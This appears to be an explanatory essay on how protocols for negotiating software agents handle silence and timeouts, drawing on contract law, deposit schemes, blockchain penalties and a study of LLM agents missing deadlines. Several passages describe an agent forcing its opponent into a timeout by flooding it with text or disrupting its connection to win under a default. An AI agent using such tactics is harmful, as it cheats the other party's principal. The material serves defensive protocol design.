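| The talks end | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The offer lapses and the turn passes | Depends on later offers | Depends on later offers | None yet |
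| Silence counts as acceptance of 380 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| The buyer's own offer of 320 binds it, and the seller takes it | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| The referee imposes a price of 350 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

A silent buyer gains from the end of the talks only if it has something to win elsewhere, as with the print shop that wanted to keep a printer from its competitor. The seller's agent seldom has a reason to silence the buyer's agent, since the seller would lose its own 50. But an outsider might have one, such as a rival that could knock the buyer's agent offline and then buy the printer itself.

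A milder default treats silence as a refusal. The offer of 380 lapses and the seller's agent makes another offer. The buyer's agent gives up a chance to name a price, but it gains if the seller's agent drops to 370 without a concession in return. The seller's agent can avoid this by repeating 380, and the protocol can end the talks after, say, three silent turns.

A party can also profit under this default by silencing the other side. In the earlier four-round negotiation, the buyer's agent had the last offer, which brought the price down to 301. If the seller's agent could make the buyer's agent miss that turn, the seller's offer in round 3 would in effect become the last one, and the price would be 399.

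Counting silence as acceptance deters stalling well. The buyer's agent could have accepted 380 in words, so it gains almost nothing by staying silent. But the seller now gets 80 if it can keep the buyer's agent from replying for a minute, and it can ask for more than 380. If it asked for 600, a silent buyer would pay 200 more than the printer is worth to it. A maximum price lodged with the referee, like the proxy instructions in spectrum auctions, would limit the buyer's losses.

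*PACT* (Sharma, 2026), a draft specification for contracts between software agents, includes a version of this default for finished work. In one optional mode, the seller gets paid once a set period, such as an hour, passes without a successful challenge to the work. A buyer whose agent is offline for that hour therefore pays unless somebody else successfully challenges the work. The standard mode releases the money only after a separate verifier approves the work.

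The protocol could also hold the buyer to its last offer of 320, which the seller could accept or reject. This does not penalize the buyer, who likes that price. By falling silent, the buyer's agent turns an ordinary bid into an ultimatum, and the buyer gains 80 if the seller accepts. The seller's agent has a reason to cause the silence only when the buyer's last offer was already generous. If that offer was 360, the seller's agent could ask for 395, make the buyer's agent time out, and fall back on 360.

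Finally, the referee could impose a price. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes a demonstration program that sets the price of every deal, whether or not anyone has gone silent. The program receives the buyer's ceiling and the seller's floor in confidence and picks the midpoint. For a trip with a ceiling of $1,000 and a floor of $910, the price is $955. Cognizant concedes that the parties may gain by misreporting their limits. A seller that gave its floor as $940 would get $970, but if it gave a floor above $1,000, there would be no deal.

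A referee that doesn't know the limits could take the midpoint of the last two offers, but that would give each side a reason to keep its offers extreme. If the buyer's agent had bid 301 instead of 320, the midpoint would fall from 350 to 340.50. An imposed even split also appeals to a party that expects less than 50 from the talks. A seller whose storage costs are about to force it down to 320 would do better to stop responding, or to keep the buyer's agent from responding.

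### Why a default has to waste something

Let s be what the silent party gets under the default, and o what the other party gets. A prompt deal would give each of them 50. To deter stalling, the protocol has to give the silent party less than it would get by replying. To avoid rewarding an agent that causes the silence, it has to give the other party no more than it would get from a prompt deal. So

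s < 50 and o ≤ 50, which means s + o < 100.

The two payoffs add up to less than the surplus of 100, so part of it must disappear or go to a third party. A default that divides the whole surplus between the two parties must break one of the two conditions. Counting silence as acceptance gives the punctual party too much, and holding the silent party to its own last offer can give the silent party too much.

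An even split seems to escape, because at exactly 50 each neither side gains from a silence. It works only if the wait itself is worth nothing. Let g be what the silent party gains from the wait, for example by watching prices elsewhere, and k what it costs an agent to silence its opponent. The conditions become

s ≤ 50 − g and o ≤ 50 + k, which means s + o ≤ 100 − g + k.

If holding an offer for a day is worth 15 and silencing the other side costs nothing, the silent party can get at most 35 and the other at most 50, so at least 15 of the surplus of 100 must go elsewhere. The referee could impose a sale in which the buyer pays 365, the seller receives 350 and a third party gets the difference. That wastes 15, while ending the talks destroys all 100. If silencing an opponent also cost 15, the default could divide the whole surplus, with 35 going to the silent party and 65 to the other. Making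 it harder to cause a silence therefore reduces the waste the default requires.

More of the surplus is wasted when the referee knows less about the deal the parties would have reached. Suppose the surplus is 100 and the referee knows only that each side would get between 30 and 70 from a prompt deal. Because either side might fall silent and either might be the weaker one, the default has to give the silent party less than 30 and the other no more than 30. More than 40 is then wasted, even if waiting itself is worth nothing.

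The third party that receives the difference should not be the referee, because the referee controls the clock and would profit from silences. Sharma applies similar reasoning to disputes over bad work. After the buyer has recovered its loss, the rest of the penalty goes by default to a recipient outside the contract, because paying the buyer more than it lost would encourage it to invent complaints.

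### Flooding the other side with text

An agent can silence its opponent by sending more than the opponent can read in time. Suppose the buyer's agent reads five pages a second and has 60 seconds to reply. If the seller's agent attaches 400 pages of conditions to its offer of 380, reading them takes 80 seconds and the buyer's agent times out. If silence counts as acceptance, the seller raises its share from 50 to 80 just by generating extra text. If silence ends the talks instead, the seller loses its 50, so it has no reason to send the extra pages unless it wants the talks to fail.

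Existing agent protocols do little to prevent this. Ye and Tan (2026) point out in *Agent Contracts* that none of them formally limits how much agents may consume or how long they may run.

A cap on message length would help if it covered everything an agent sends in one turn. Otherwise the seller's agent could split its 400 pages into 400 messages. But some deals need long documents, and a cap low enough to stop flooding might exclude them. The referee could instead give the recipient extra reading time for each page. The buyer's agent would then have time to answer, but the seller's agent could use long documents to prolong the talks. Deducting the extra time from the sender's time budget fixes that, because sending 400 pages would leave the seller's agent with 80 seconds less to think.

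The buyer's agent can also protect itself if the protocol lets it refuse a message unread. A simple program can check the length of an offer before the language model reads it, and send a one-word refusal if the offer is too long. This works against long messages but not against an attack on the agent's network connection, which can block the refusal too. The default outcome when a party stays silent therefore still has to be one that doesn't benefit the attacker.

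### Acceptances that arrive late or never

Suppose the seller's agent offers a printer for 350 and the buyer's agent accepts within five seconds, but the network loses the acceptance. If silence ends the talks, the seller may sell the printer to someone else while the buyer is ordering toner for it. If the offer lapses and the seller's agent makes a new one, the buyer's agent can detect that something went wrong and accept again. Counting silence as acceptance gives the right result here only because the buyer had agreed.

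Contract law has rules for who bears this risk. The United Nations sales convention (1980) covers many sales of goods between businesses in different countries. Under its article 18, an acceptance takes effect when it reaches the party that made the offer, and has no effect if it doesn't arrive within the time that party set. The buyer in the example therefore has no contract. But once a contract exists, a party that sends a notice about it by suitable means can generally rely on that notice under the convention, even if it never arrives.

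A late acceptance can still take effect under article 21 if the party that made the offer confirms it "without delay". A digest of court decisions published by UNCITRAL (2016), the UN's trade-law commission, includes a German case in which two months was too long to wait before confirming and another in which one week was acceptable. Periods like these would let a seller's agent that received a late acceptance watch the market and confirm the sale only if prices fell. A protocol for software agents could instead require confirmation within five seconds.

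Article 21 also excuses some late acceptances. If a written acceptance shows that it would have arrived on time had transmission been normal, it counts unless the other party promptly objects. So if the seller stays silent, the deal is complete even though the buyer's acceptance arrived late. UNCITRAL found no reported cases that applied this rule, so there is little guidance on what evidence a court would want from a software agent.

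A protocol can avoid most of these disputes by providing that a deal exists once the referee records the acceptance. Sharma similarly makes the neutral service's clock decisive for every deadline. The buyer's agent can resend its acceptance until the referee confirms it, with the same identification number on every copy so that it doesn't buy two printers. If the network then loses a message between the referee and the seller, the seller learns of the deal later, but the deal still stands. The buyer still bears the risk that none of the copies reaches the referee in time.

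### An agent that fails after agreeing

A party can also go silent after making a deal. In the contract-net protocol, from 1980, a manager asks several workers for proposals and awards a job to one of them. Foojay's *When an agent dies after saying yes* (2026) gives the example of a worker that wins a job turning a PDF into text and then crashes. Under the protocol, the worker should report either a result or a failure, but a crashed program sends neither, and the manager gets no error message.

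The article's solution is to make assignments expire. The manager gives each worker twice the worker's own time estimate plus a margin, normally 30 seconds. A worker that estimates ten minutes gets 20.5 minutes, and one that estimates two seconds gets 34 seconds. The manager stores these deadlines in a database, so they survive if the manager crashes too. It checks once a second for expired assignments and offers those jobs again.

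A silent worker may only be slow, so two results can arrive for one job if the manager reassigns it. The manager therefore numbers every attempt and accepts a result only if the job is still assigned to that worker under that attempt number. The original worker's result doesn't count if it arrives after reassignment.

Foojay also reports a case in which the manager itself made jobs look late. After a restart, it checked for expired jobs before reading the results that had arrived while it was down, so it treated finished jobs as overdue and ran them again. The manager now waits five seconds after a restart before checking, which usually gives it time to read those results first but doesn't guarantee it.

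Reassigning the job may be enough when one owner runs the manager and all the workers. But if strangers could miss a deadline without penalty, a worker could agree to a job, keep looking for better-paid work and drop the job if it found some. A seller that had agreed to sell the printer for 350 could likewise go silent while it looked for a higher price. Sharma therefore adds a penalty. If the deadline passes without a delivery in the required form, the seller loses some or all of a deposit and the buyer gets its money back. An earlier version of the specification had no rule for a missed deadline, so the buyer's money could have stayed locked up forever.

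Ignoring late results can also reward the waiting party. A manager that receives the finished text a minute late can read it and use it without paying, so it might set the deadline too tight or send the PDF slowly to use up the worker's time. A referee can remove this incentive by withholding the result until the manager agrees to pay.

### When the law treats silence as consent

A default that counts silence as acceptance may not be enforceable. Article 18 of the United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods provides that "Silence or inactivity does not in itself amount to acceptance." A seller's agent therefore can't create a sale just by announcing that it will treat a minute of silence as acceptance.

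The words "in itself" leave room for exceptions, mainly when past dealings or trade customs give silence a meaning. UNCITRAL (2004), an earlier digest of cases, describes a US court's view that two companies' past dealings obliged one of them to object promptly to an offer, so its delay amounted to acceptance. A Danish court found no acceptance between parties that had never dealt with each other. In a German case, a buyer failed to prove that silence counted as consent under an international custom. Two agents that have just met in an online marketplace have no past dealings, so their situation is much closer to the Danish case than to the American one.

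US contract law starts from a similar position. The legal scholar Williston, in *When Silence And Inaction May Amount To Assent*, writes that people generally have a right not to answer offers. A textbook chapter, *Exceptions* (2016), lists three situations from the Restatement, an influential summary of US contract law, in which silence can still count as acceptance:

- Someone takes the benefit of services that they could have refused, knowing that the provider expects payment.
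- The offer allows acceptance by silence, and the silent party intends to accept.
- Because of previous dealings, it is reasonable to expect a party that doesn't want the deal to say so.

The exception that depends on intention is hard to apply to an agent that crashed or never received the offer. In *Silent Inaction With Intent To Accept*, Williston notes that silence "may be due to a variety of causes" and is ambiguous even when the offeror has said that no reply will mean yes.

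Courts have sometimes used silence against a party that kept the other waiting. In *Cole-McIntyre-Norfleet Co. v. Holloway*, a seller of meal had weekly opportunities to tell a customer that it was rejecting his order, but didn't. The trial court found the delay unreasonable and treated the seller's silence as acceptance, and the appeal court upheld this. A rule like that stops a seller from holding an order open while it watches the market. But the court has to decide whether each delay was reasonable, which takes much longer than a referee can spend on a negotiation over a printer.

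### What agreeing to the rules beforehand changes

The parties can agree in advance on what silence will mean. Butler and Mueller (2016), in *Acceptance of an Offer*, explain that the sales convention's rules on acceptance aren't mandatory, so the parties can exclude or change them. If both principals sign up to a marketplace whose rules count a minute's silence as acceptance, the acceptance rests on that earlier agreement as well as on the silence. The principal, or somebody with authority to consent on the principal's behalf, has to agree to such a rule before the silence, so a line in the seller's offer isn't enough.

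The Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national legislation that UNCITRAL adopted in 2024, also allows for such rules. According to the accompanying guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), platform rules can set the conditions for automated deals if the parties have agreed to them. Under the Model Law, a contract isn't invalid merely because no human reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's actions count as those of the person who uses it.

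The Model Law has no rule on silence. It deals with a system's "actions", which, according to the guide, ordinarily consist of outputs. An agent that times out has produced no output, so it is unclear whether its silence would count as an action. A marketplace that wants a particular default for silence should therefore write it into its rules.

An optional article protects a party from actions of its own system that it couldn't reasonably have expected. The other side can't rely on such an action if it knew, or should have known, that the first party didn't expect it. The guide applies this to transmission errors and interference by third parties. If a court did treat a timeout as an action, a seller that had caused it by flooding the buyer's agent would struggle to claim it didn't know the timeout was unexpected. But the parties' agreement overrides the article, and a buyer that had accepted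 a rule on silence might find it hard to argue that it didn't expect the result. The marketplace's rules should therefore state that an agent can't benefit from a silence it caused, although somebody would have to prove the cause.

Prior consent may not be enough to make silence count as acceptance when the buyer is a consumer. The sales convention doesn't normally cover goods bought for personal or household use, so the parties can't rely on the freedom it gives them to change its rules. The Model Law does apply to consumer deals but leaves consumer protection law in force. UNCITRAL notes that such laws may limit or prohibit the use of automated systems. A purchase made by silence could therefore be unenforceable under a country's consumer law, even if the consumer had ticked a box agreeing to it. Letting the offer lapse or ending the talks avoids this problem because neither results in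 a purchase.

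## Deposits that a late party loses

A charge for lateness works only if the late party pays it. If an agent owes $25 for a late reply, its principal can refuse to pay, and few people would sue a stranger abroad over $25. With a deposit, the referee takes the money before the talks begin, deducts any charges, and returns the rest at the end. The referee never has to collect a debt, but it can't charge more than the deposit.

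### How large a deposit has to be

The deposit must at least match the largest gain from stalling, so $25 would cover the $22 gain in the example with a noon deadline. If the referee charges by the minute, the deposit also caps the total charge. At $1.40 a minute, $25 runs out after about 18 minutes and further waiting is free, so the protocol needs to end the talks or apply another default at that point.

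A dealer also shouldn't be able to back several negotiations with one deposit. If $25 covered ten negotiations at once, the dealer could stall in all ten for an expected gain of $220 and lose only $25.

The deposit can't be larger than honest parties are able and willing to lodge. Tying up $25 for a day costs less than a cent in interest, but a dealer with 10,000 open negotiations would have to lodge $250,000. Some gains from delay are too large for any reasonable deposit to offset. If blocking its competitor had been worth $500 to the print shop, the deposit would have had to exceed $450, and few people would lodge that much to buy a $350 printer.

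### Who should get the money

The referee can pay a lost deposit to the other negotiator or a third party, or destroy it (called "burning" on a blockchain).

| Recipient | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The other negotiator | Compensates it for the wait | It profits from making its opponent late |
| A third party | Neither negotiator profits from lateness | The late party may secretly control the recipient |
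| Nobody | Nobody can recover the money | The punctual party gets no compensation |

If the late party can recover part of its deposit, the deposit has to be larger. Suppose a marketplace shares lost deposits equally among all its accounts, and one dealer secretly runs 40% of them. The dealer gets back $10 of every $25 it loses, so it loses only $15 by stalling and can gain $22. To deter the dealer, the deposit would have to be at least $22/0.6, or about $37.

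The referee can also split the money. If a half-day wait costs the seller $5 in storage, the referee could pay the seller $5 and destroy the other $20. The seller then breaks even on the delay and has no reason to cause one.

### A swap in which the amounts assign the blame

Deposits can sometimes compensate the right party even if nobody can tell who broke off a deal. *Hedging Against Sore Loser Attacks in Cross-Chain Transactions* (Xue and Herlihy, 2021) shows how this works when Alice and Bob swap assets recorded on different blockchains.

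In an ordinary swap of this kind, each party locks its asset in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. Alice locks hers first, then Bob locks his. Alice claims Bob's asset by sending his contract a secret number. This makes the number public, so Bob can use it to claim Alice's asset. If a contract doesn't receive the number in time, it returns the asset to its owner.

Neither party can steal from the other, but either can quit halfway and leave the other's asset stuck. If each step may take 12 hours, Bob can tie up Alice's asset for 36 hours and Alice can tie up Bob's for 12. A party may want to quit because the asset it was going to receive has lost value. Xue and Herlihy point out that when prices are volatile, a party can also profit by carrying out the swap as slowly as possible.

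Each side could post a deposit to compensate the other, but the contract holding Bob's deposit can't read data from the other blockchain. If nobody claims Alice's asset, the contract can't determine whether Bob failed to lock his asset or Alice failed to reveal the number.

Xue and Herlihy solve this by making Alice's deposit larger. Suppose compensation is set at 3 if Alice quits and 2 if Bob does. Alice lodges both amounts, 5 in total, and Bob lodges 2. With 12 hours per step, the swap runs as follows:

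1. By hour 12, Alice lodges 5 on Bob's blockchain.
2. By hour 24, Bob lodges 2 on Alice's blockchain.
3. By hour 36, Alice locks her asset.
4. By hour 48, Bob locks his asset.
5. By hour 60, Alice uses the secret number to claim Bob's asset.
6. By hour 72, Bob uses it to claim Alice's asset.

In both contracts, if an asset was locked and nobody claimed it in time, its owner gets the other side's deposit. Otherwise, the deposit goes back to the party that made it.

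| What happens | Alice's deposit of 5 | Bob's deposit of 2 | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both complete the swap | Returns to Alice | Returns to Bob | Nobody pays |
| Bob quits after step 3 | Returns to Alice | Goes to Alice | Bob pays Alice 2 |
| Alice quits after step 4 | Goes to Bob | Goes to Alice | Alice pays Bob 3 |

When Alice quits, Bob loses his deposit although he did nothing wrong, but the extra 2 in Alice's deposit compensates him. Each party ends up with the right amount without either contract identifying who quit.

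The same idea works in longer chains. If Carol's failure to deliver to Bob stops him from delivering to Alice, Bob's deposit compensates Alice and Carol's compensates Bob. But the deposits can become very large. If everyone in a group trades with everyone else, the largest deposit grows exponentially with the size of the group, although extra preliminary rounds can reduce this to steady growth.

Large swaps have a similar problem, because a party may not want to risk a big deposit before the other side has lodged anything. Xue and Herlihy protect each deposit with a smaller one lodged earlier. In a swap of assets worth $1 million each, with deposits of about 1%, the larger deposit could rise from $4 to $300 and then to $20,000. Whoever goes first is still unprotected, but risks only $4.

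These deposits are mainly meant to compensate honest parties, and they don't always make quitting or delay unprofitable. Suppose each asset was worth 100 and Bob's falls to 90 after he locks it. If Alice quits, she avoids a loss of 10 and pays only 3. She can also watch the price for free until just before hour 60, because she loses the deposit only if she misses the deadline.

### When an honest party is too slow

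For the swap, Xue and Herlihy assume that each party's action takes effect and becomes visible to the other within a fixed time, which is 12 hours in the example. They also exclude attacks on the blockchains themselves. If a message takes longer than the fixed time, the contracts treat its sender like a party that quit.

| Step completed too late | What the slow party loses |
|---|---|
| Bob locks his asset | 2 |
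| Alice claims Bob's asset | 3, or her asset and 5 if Bob can read the number in her late message |
| Bob claims Alice's asset | His asset and 2 |

The last case is the worst for Bob. Alice has already claimed his asset, and when his claim arrives late, her contract returns her asset to her. Bob loses far more than his deposit, even though he followed every rule he could. If one trusted referee holds both the money and the goods, it can avoid this by exchanging them in a single operation.

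### Charging for absence on Ethereum

Ethereum charges nodes for being absent, whatever the cause, and does so on a large scale. Its validators are nodes that have each deposited a stake, usually 32 ether, the network's currency. They vote on blocks in 6.4-minute periods called epochs. A block becomes final, and practically irreversible, once validators with two-thirds of the total stake have voted for it. If validators with more than a third of the stake are absent, no new blocks become final.

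The inactivity leak is Ethereum's remedy for this. It gradually reduces the stakes of absent validators until those still voting again hold two-thirds of the total. *Byzantine Attacks Exploiting Penalties in Ethereum PoS* (2024) sets out the rules. The leak starts after four epochs without a new final block. Each validator has an inactivity score, which rises by 4 for every epoch it misses and falls by 1 for every epoch in which it votes. In each epoch of the leak, a validator loses

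score × stake / 2²⁶.

Because the score keeps rising, the loss grows roughly with the square of the time away. The table shows what a validator would lose if it were absent from the start of the leak.

| Time absent | Share of stake lost |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.15% |
| 1 week | 7% |
| 2 weeks | 26% |
| About 3 weeks (4,685 epochs) | 48%, followed by removal |

A validator therefore loses very little in a short outage but a lot in a long one. If validators with 40% of the stake go offline, they lose a quarter of their stakes in about two weeks, and the rest then hold two-thirds of the total. A validator that returns after a week keeps losing money for a while, because its score falls much more slowly than it rose.

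The first inactivity leak occurred in May 2023. A leak reduces absent validators' stakes whatever the cause of their absence, which is dangerous if a network fault splits the validators into two groups. Each group treats the other as absent and reduces the other's stake on its own copy of the blockchain. Eventually, each group can hold two-thirds of the stake on its own copy, and the two groups can finalize contradictory blocks.

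*Byzantine Attacks* shows that dishonest validators can speed this up. Suppose they hold 20% of the stake and vote in both groups, while the honest validators are split evenly. Each group then has 60% of the stake voting and 40% absent, so contradictory blocks can become final after about two weeks instead of three. In other scenarios, the penalties meant to keep the network running shrink the honest validators' stake until the dishonest validators hold more than one-third of the total, which is enough to threaten the blockchain's safety.

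### Punishing both sides or only the silent one

A validator's votes can go missing even when the validator is online. In the forum thread *The governance / fairness tradeoff in Casper*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin considered an attacker who controls at least half the validators and blocks the others' votes. Under the protocol, this looks the same as the victims going offline through their own fault.

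Buterin described two responses. The first penalizes both groups heavily, which gives everyone a reason to make sure votes get through. But validators take part voluntarily and may leave if they keep losing money through no fault of their own. The second penalizes only those who appear offline. Innocent validators would then lose their deposits on the attacker's chain, but they could continue on a separate chain where the attacker loses its deposits instead. Users would decide which chain to keep, a process Buterin considered expensive and risky.

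As a compromise, he proposed penalizing both sides for small faults and limiting the losses of those who appear online during large ones. Another participant in the thread preferred to penalize only offline validators, arguing that collective penalties would make people angry about each other's innocent mistakes.

Two negotiators face the same choice. If the buyer and the seller each lodge $25, and the referee destroys both deposits whenever a reply is missing, the buyer's agent has less reason to stall and the seller's agent has less reason to knock it offline. As the discussion of defaults showed, deterring both kinds of misconduct usually means losing some value. Here, if the other side's innocent faults cause missing replies in 2% of negotiations, each party loses an average of 50 cents per negotiation to those faults. A negotiator that suspects its opponent of silencing it also can't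 start a separate chain, and can only move to another marketplace.

### How small losses can drive honest parties away

*Discouragement Attacks* (Buterin, 2018) describes how an attacker can exploit voluntary participation by reducing other validators' income until they leave. Suppose 100 validators share a fixed reward of $100, and an attacker who runs 51 of them blocks votes from the other 49. The victims earn nothing and eventually quit, so the attacker's income rises from $51 to $100. With fewer honest validators left, attacking the blockchain itself also becomes cheaper.

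Buterin measures such attacks by their griefing factor, the loss an attacker causes to others for every dollar it gives up. In this example the factor is infinite, because blocking votes costs the attacker nothing. A collective penalty makes the attack expensive. Suppose every validator's pay depends on turnout. If an attacker with 50 validators blocks ten others from voting, turnout is 90% and pay falls from $1 to 90 cents.

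| Group | Loss |
|---|---|
| 50 attacking validators | $5 |
| 10 blocked validators | $10 |
| 40 other validators | $4 |

The attacker loses $5 and the others lose $14, a griefing factor of 2.8. In Buterin's model, the factor is close to 3 when the attacker blocks very few votes and falls to 2 when it blocks everyone else's. The collective penalty also lets a minority harm the rest by going offline, though the minority can't make the others lose more than it loses itself.

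Even with a collective penalty, an attack can be profitable once some validators leave, because those who stay earn more. Suppose an attack costs each victim $3 and the attacker $1 per validator. In one version of Buterin's model, the total reward is fixed, so each remaining validator gains $1.50 when others leave, and the attacker makes a net profit of 50 cents per validator. If the total reward instead grows with the square root of the number of validators, each remaining validator gains only $1 and the attacker breaks even.

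*An analysis of griefs and griefing factors* notes that attackers often have interests outside the system they attack. A designer may not know what a print shop gains from blocking a competitor, but can still calculate how much the shop loses for each dollar of harm it causes.

An attacker may be able to control other participants' messages from outside a protocol. *Routing Attacks in Ethereum PoS*, by Doumanidis and Apostolaki, describes attacks that combine weaknesses in internet routing with Ethereum's rewards and penalties.

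Deposits could expose a negotiation marketplace to similar attacks. Suppose an honest seller earns $5 per negotiation before penalties and loses a $25 deposit in one negotiation out of ten, leaving it $2.50 on average. If a competitor disrupts the seller's connection and doubles its timeouts, the seller earns nothing on average and may leave. Destroying the lost deposits doesn't prevent this, because the competitor profits from the seller's departure rather than from the deposits.

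Buterin suggests limiting how quickly validators can leave, so that an attacker has to pay for longer. Another idea is to let people join on the condition that enough others do too. Buterin concedes that none of the defences is perfect. A marketplace also couldn't easily stop a seller from leaving, since it can keep a deposit but can't make anyone negotiate.

### Paying to withdraw from an agreement

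A similar rule, which also ignores the cause, appeared in research on automated negotiation long before these blockchains existed. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) describes agreements from which either party can withdraw by paying the other a penalty fixed in advance. The party that withdraws doesn't have to give a reason, so it gains nothing by inventing an excuse.

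Paying the penalty to the other party can itself cause delay, because each side may wait for the other to withdraw first. Suppose a seller has agreed to sell for $350, the penalty is $20, and another buyer now offers $375. The seller gets $355 by withdrawing. If it waits and the first buyer withdraws, it gets the new price plus the penalty, or $395. Let p be the probability that the buyer will withdraw. Waiting is better for the seller if

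395p + 350(1 − p) > 355,

or whenever p is above 1/9. If the penalty went to a third party instead, waiting would pay only when p was above 1/5. The destination of the money therefore affects how long the parties hold back, although a seller would still have some reason to wait.

Sandholm and Lesser prove that, despite this waiting, a right to withdraw can increase both sides' expected gains and allow some deals that would otherwise be impossible. To stop each agent from trying to answer last, they suggest that both send their decisions encrypted and then exchange keys, so neither can change its decision after reading the other's. But an agent could withhold its key, so this exchange needs a deadline too.

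*A Contract Decommitment Protocol for Automated Negotiation in Time Variant Environments*, by Bergenti, Poggi and Somacher, lets agents withdraw from or reopen an agreement until the job is done, and leaves penalties optional. Without a penalty, each side has a free option to back out or renegotiate.

A penalty can also increase with time. In experiments by An, Lesser and Sim, in *Decommitment in Multi-resource Negotiation*, agents could withdraw for up to six rounds after an agreement, for a penalty of

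10% of the price × √(rounds elapsed / 6).

On a price of $350, this comes to about $14 after one round, $25 after three and $35 after six. A charge that grows with the square root of time would also suit late replies when the late party gains by watching prices elsewhere, because that gain grows in the same way. If the charge were large enough, it would match the gain at every moment, which a steady charge per minute would not.

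Agents could also negotiate the size of the penalty. In the experiments in *Negotiation Over Decommitment Penalty* (An and Lesser, 2011), agents that bargained over the penalty as well as the price achieved a higher total gain than agents whose penalties were set from outside. Negotiating the amount is less useful for deposits against stalling, which have to be in place before the talks begin. If the agents negotiated the deposit first, they could stall in that negotiation.

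### Deposits that poorer parties can't afford

A deposit large enough to deter a rich attacker may exclude honest people with less money. Nehab and colleagues make this objection to some protocols for settling blockchain disputes, where the deposit is called a bond. They compared their own protocol, Dave, with PRT, an earlier protocol by two of the same researchers, and BoLD, a rival, under an attack costing 3 million ether. The table shows how much ether an honest participant would need.

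| Protocol | Deposit | Other expenses | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 3 | 7 | 5 weeks |
| PRT, simplified to one stage | 1 | 1 | 22 weeks |
| BoLD, simplified to one stage | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 week |
| BoLD, with three stages | 3,600 | 461,539 | 1 week |

By these figures, BoLD settles the dispute fastest but requires far more money. An honest participant who wins gets the deposit and expenses back, but must raise the money first. People can pool their money to meet the requirement, but they then depend on others to take part. The comparison comes from Dave's designers and uses an extremely expensive attack, which favours their protocol.

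Dave can use small deposits because it defeats false claims by checking the disputed computation. Nehab and colleagues argue that it would be secure even without deposits, and they set the bond at 3 ether mainly to reimburse the winner's costs. A negotiation protocol has no similar check that exposes stalling, so a deposit smaller than the gain from delay would make delay profitable again. A marketplace or an insurer could provide the deposit for a poorer party, but it would then have to recover any loss from that party or bear it.

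### When the reward doesn't reach honest challengers

Deposits in dispute protocols also have to pay people to look for false claims. Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, study whether this can work when some challengers secretly cooperate with the cheat. Their two goals are that honest challengers don't lose money on average and that the cheat and its accomplices lose at least a chosen share of the deposit.

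If only one challenger can win the reward, Lee and colleagues find that no design can guarantee both goals on a large scale. The result depends on who decides the order of the challenges:

- If the cheat sells first place, an accomplice can outbid everyone, because its payment goes back to the cheat. Honest challengers never win and lose the cost of checking the claim.
- If an outside operator sells first place, competition can push the price so high that the winner can't recover that cost.
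- If the order is random, the reward has to grow with the number of challengers, since each has a smaller chance of winning.

Both goals become possible if every valid challenger gets an equal share and the protocol destroys part of the deposit. Let D be the cheat's deposit, N the number of challengers, c the highest cost of a challenge and φ the share of challengers who are accomplices. Let η be the smallest share of the deposit that the cheat's side must lose. The share α that the protocol pays out has to satisfy

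Nc/D ≤ α ≤ min(1, (1 − η)/φ).

Suppose the deposit is $1,000, and 20 challengers each spend $10. Eight of them are accomplices, and the designer wants the cheat's side to lose at least 70% of the deposit. The protocol can pay out between 20% and 75% of the deposit. At 50%, each challenger gets $25, which more than covers the cost, and the accomplices recover $200, so the cheat's side loses $800 of the deposit. If the protocol paid out the whole deposit, the accomplices would recover $400 and the loss would be $600.

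These results assume that fewer than half the challengers are accomplices and that the protocol can include every valid challenge. Lee and colleagues classify both Dave and BoLD as single-winner designs, so an honest participant may be less sure of being reimbursed than the bond comparison suggests. But their model has only one stage, while Dave and BoLD settle disputes in many steps.

A marketplace with a trusted referee doesn't need to reward anyone for noticing a late reply, because the referee can check its own clock. If the parties suspected the referee of recording false times, the marketplace might need outside challengers, but paying them would help only if they had independent evidence of when each reply arrived.

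## The cost to agents that are late through no fault, and whether to excuse them

A referee that keeps a deposit whenever a reply is late will sometimes take money from an agent that was trying to answer promptly. The cost to honest principals depends mainly on how often their agents are late and for how long.

### Agents that run out of time by accident

Some agents lose deals because they don't notice that time is running out. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of language-model agents negotiate a job offer, one as the hiring manager and the other as the candidate. The agents had to agree on seven terms, including salary, starting date and location. Each agent had a private table of how many points each option was worth to it. The agents valued the terms differently, so both could gain by trading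 a concession on one term for one on another. Either could also walk away to an alternative worth 4,500 points.

Each pair had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to agree. The clock counted the time the models took to respond, plus a simulated speaking time of one minute for every 150 words. The agents had no clock of their own. They learned the limit at the start, and in half the negotiations every message from the opponent also came with the number of seconds left.

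The main test paired two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, in 100 negotiations for each limit and condition.

| Time limit | Deals when agents knew only the limit | Deals when agents saw the time left |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |
| All three | 4% | 32% |

With the countdown, the odds of acceptance were about six times higher for offers of equal value, while what the agents offered and how much they wrote hardly changed. Without it, the agents averaged 627 words per negotiation, which took up about 250 seconds of speaking time alone, and most were still haggling when time ran out.

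When Sehgal and colleagues instead gave the same model limits of five to nine messages, 98% to 100% of the pairs reached a deal, and every failure came from an agent that chose its alternative. The model could therefore negotiate under a limit but paced itself badly against a clock. The comparison isn't exact, because an agent with a message limit loses nothing by writing long messages.

Models that reasoned at length had a different problem. GPT-5 produced about 1,800 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per message, so its pairs exchanged only two or three messages before time ran out. They reached a deal in 1% of negotiations without the countdown and 3.3% with it. Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B model managed about two messages with its reasoning switched on, and made no deals without the countdown. With reasoning off, it managed about eight messages and made deals in 31% of negotiations. GPT-4.1,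 which doesn't reason separately before answering, did best of the models tested, making deals in 45% of negotiations without the countdown and 72% with it. None of the slow agents was trying to stall, but they still lost deals because of the deadline.

In May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues tried two other prompts on three of the models. One repeated the total limit at every turn, and the other told the agents to estimate the time left from the number of words so far. The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal. Each row has its own baseline because the models' results shifted between batches.

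| Model | Prompt tested | Limit stated once | With the tested prompt | Time left shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Repeat the limit | 40.0 | 47.3 | 68.0 |
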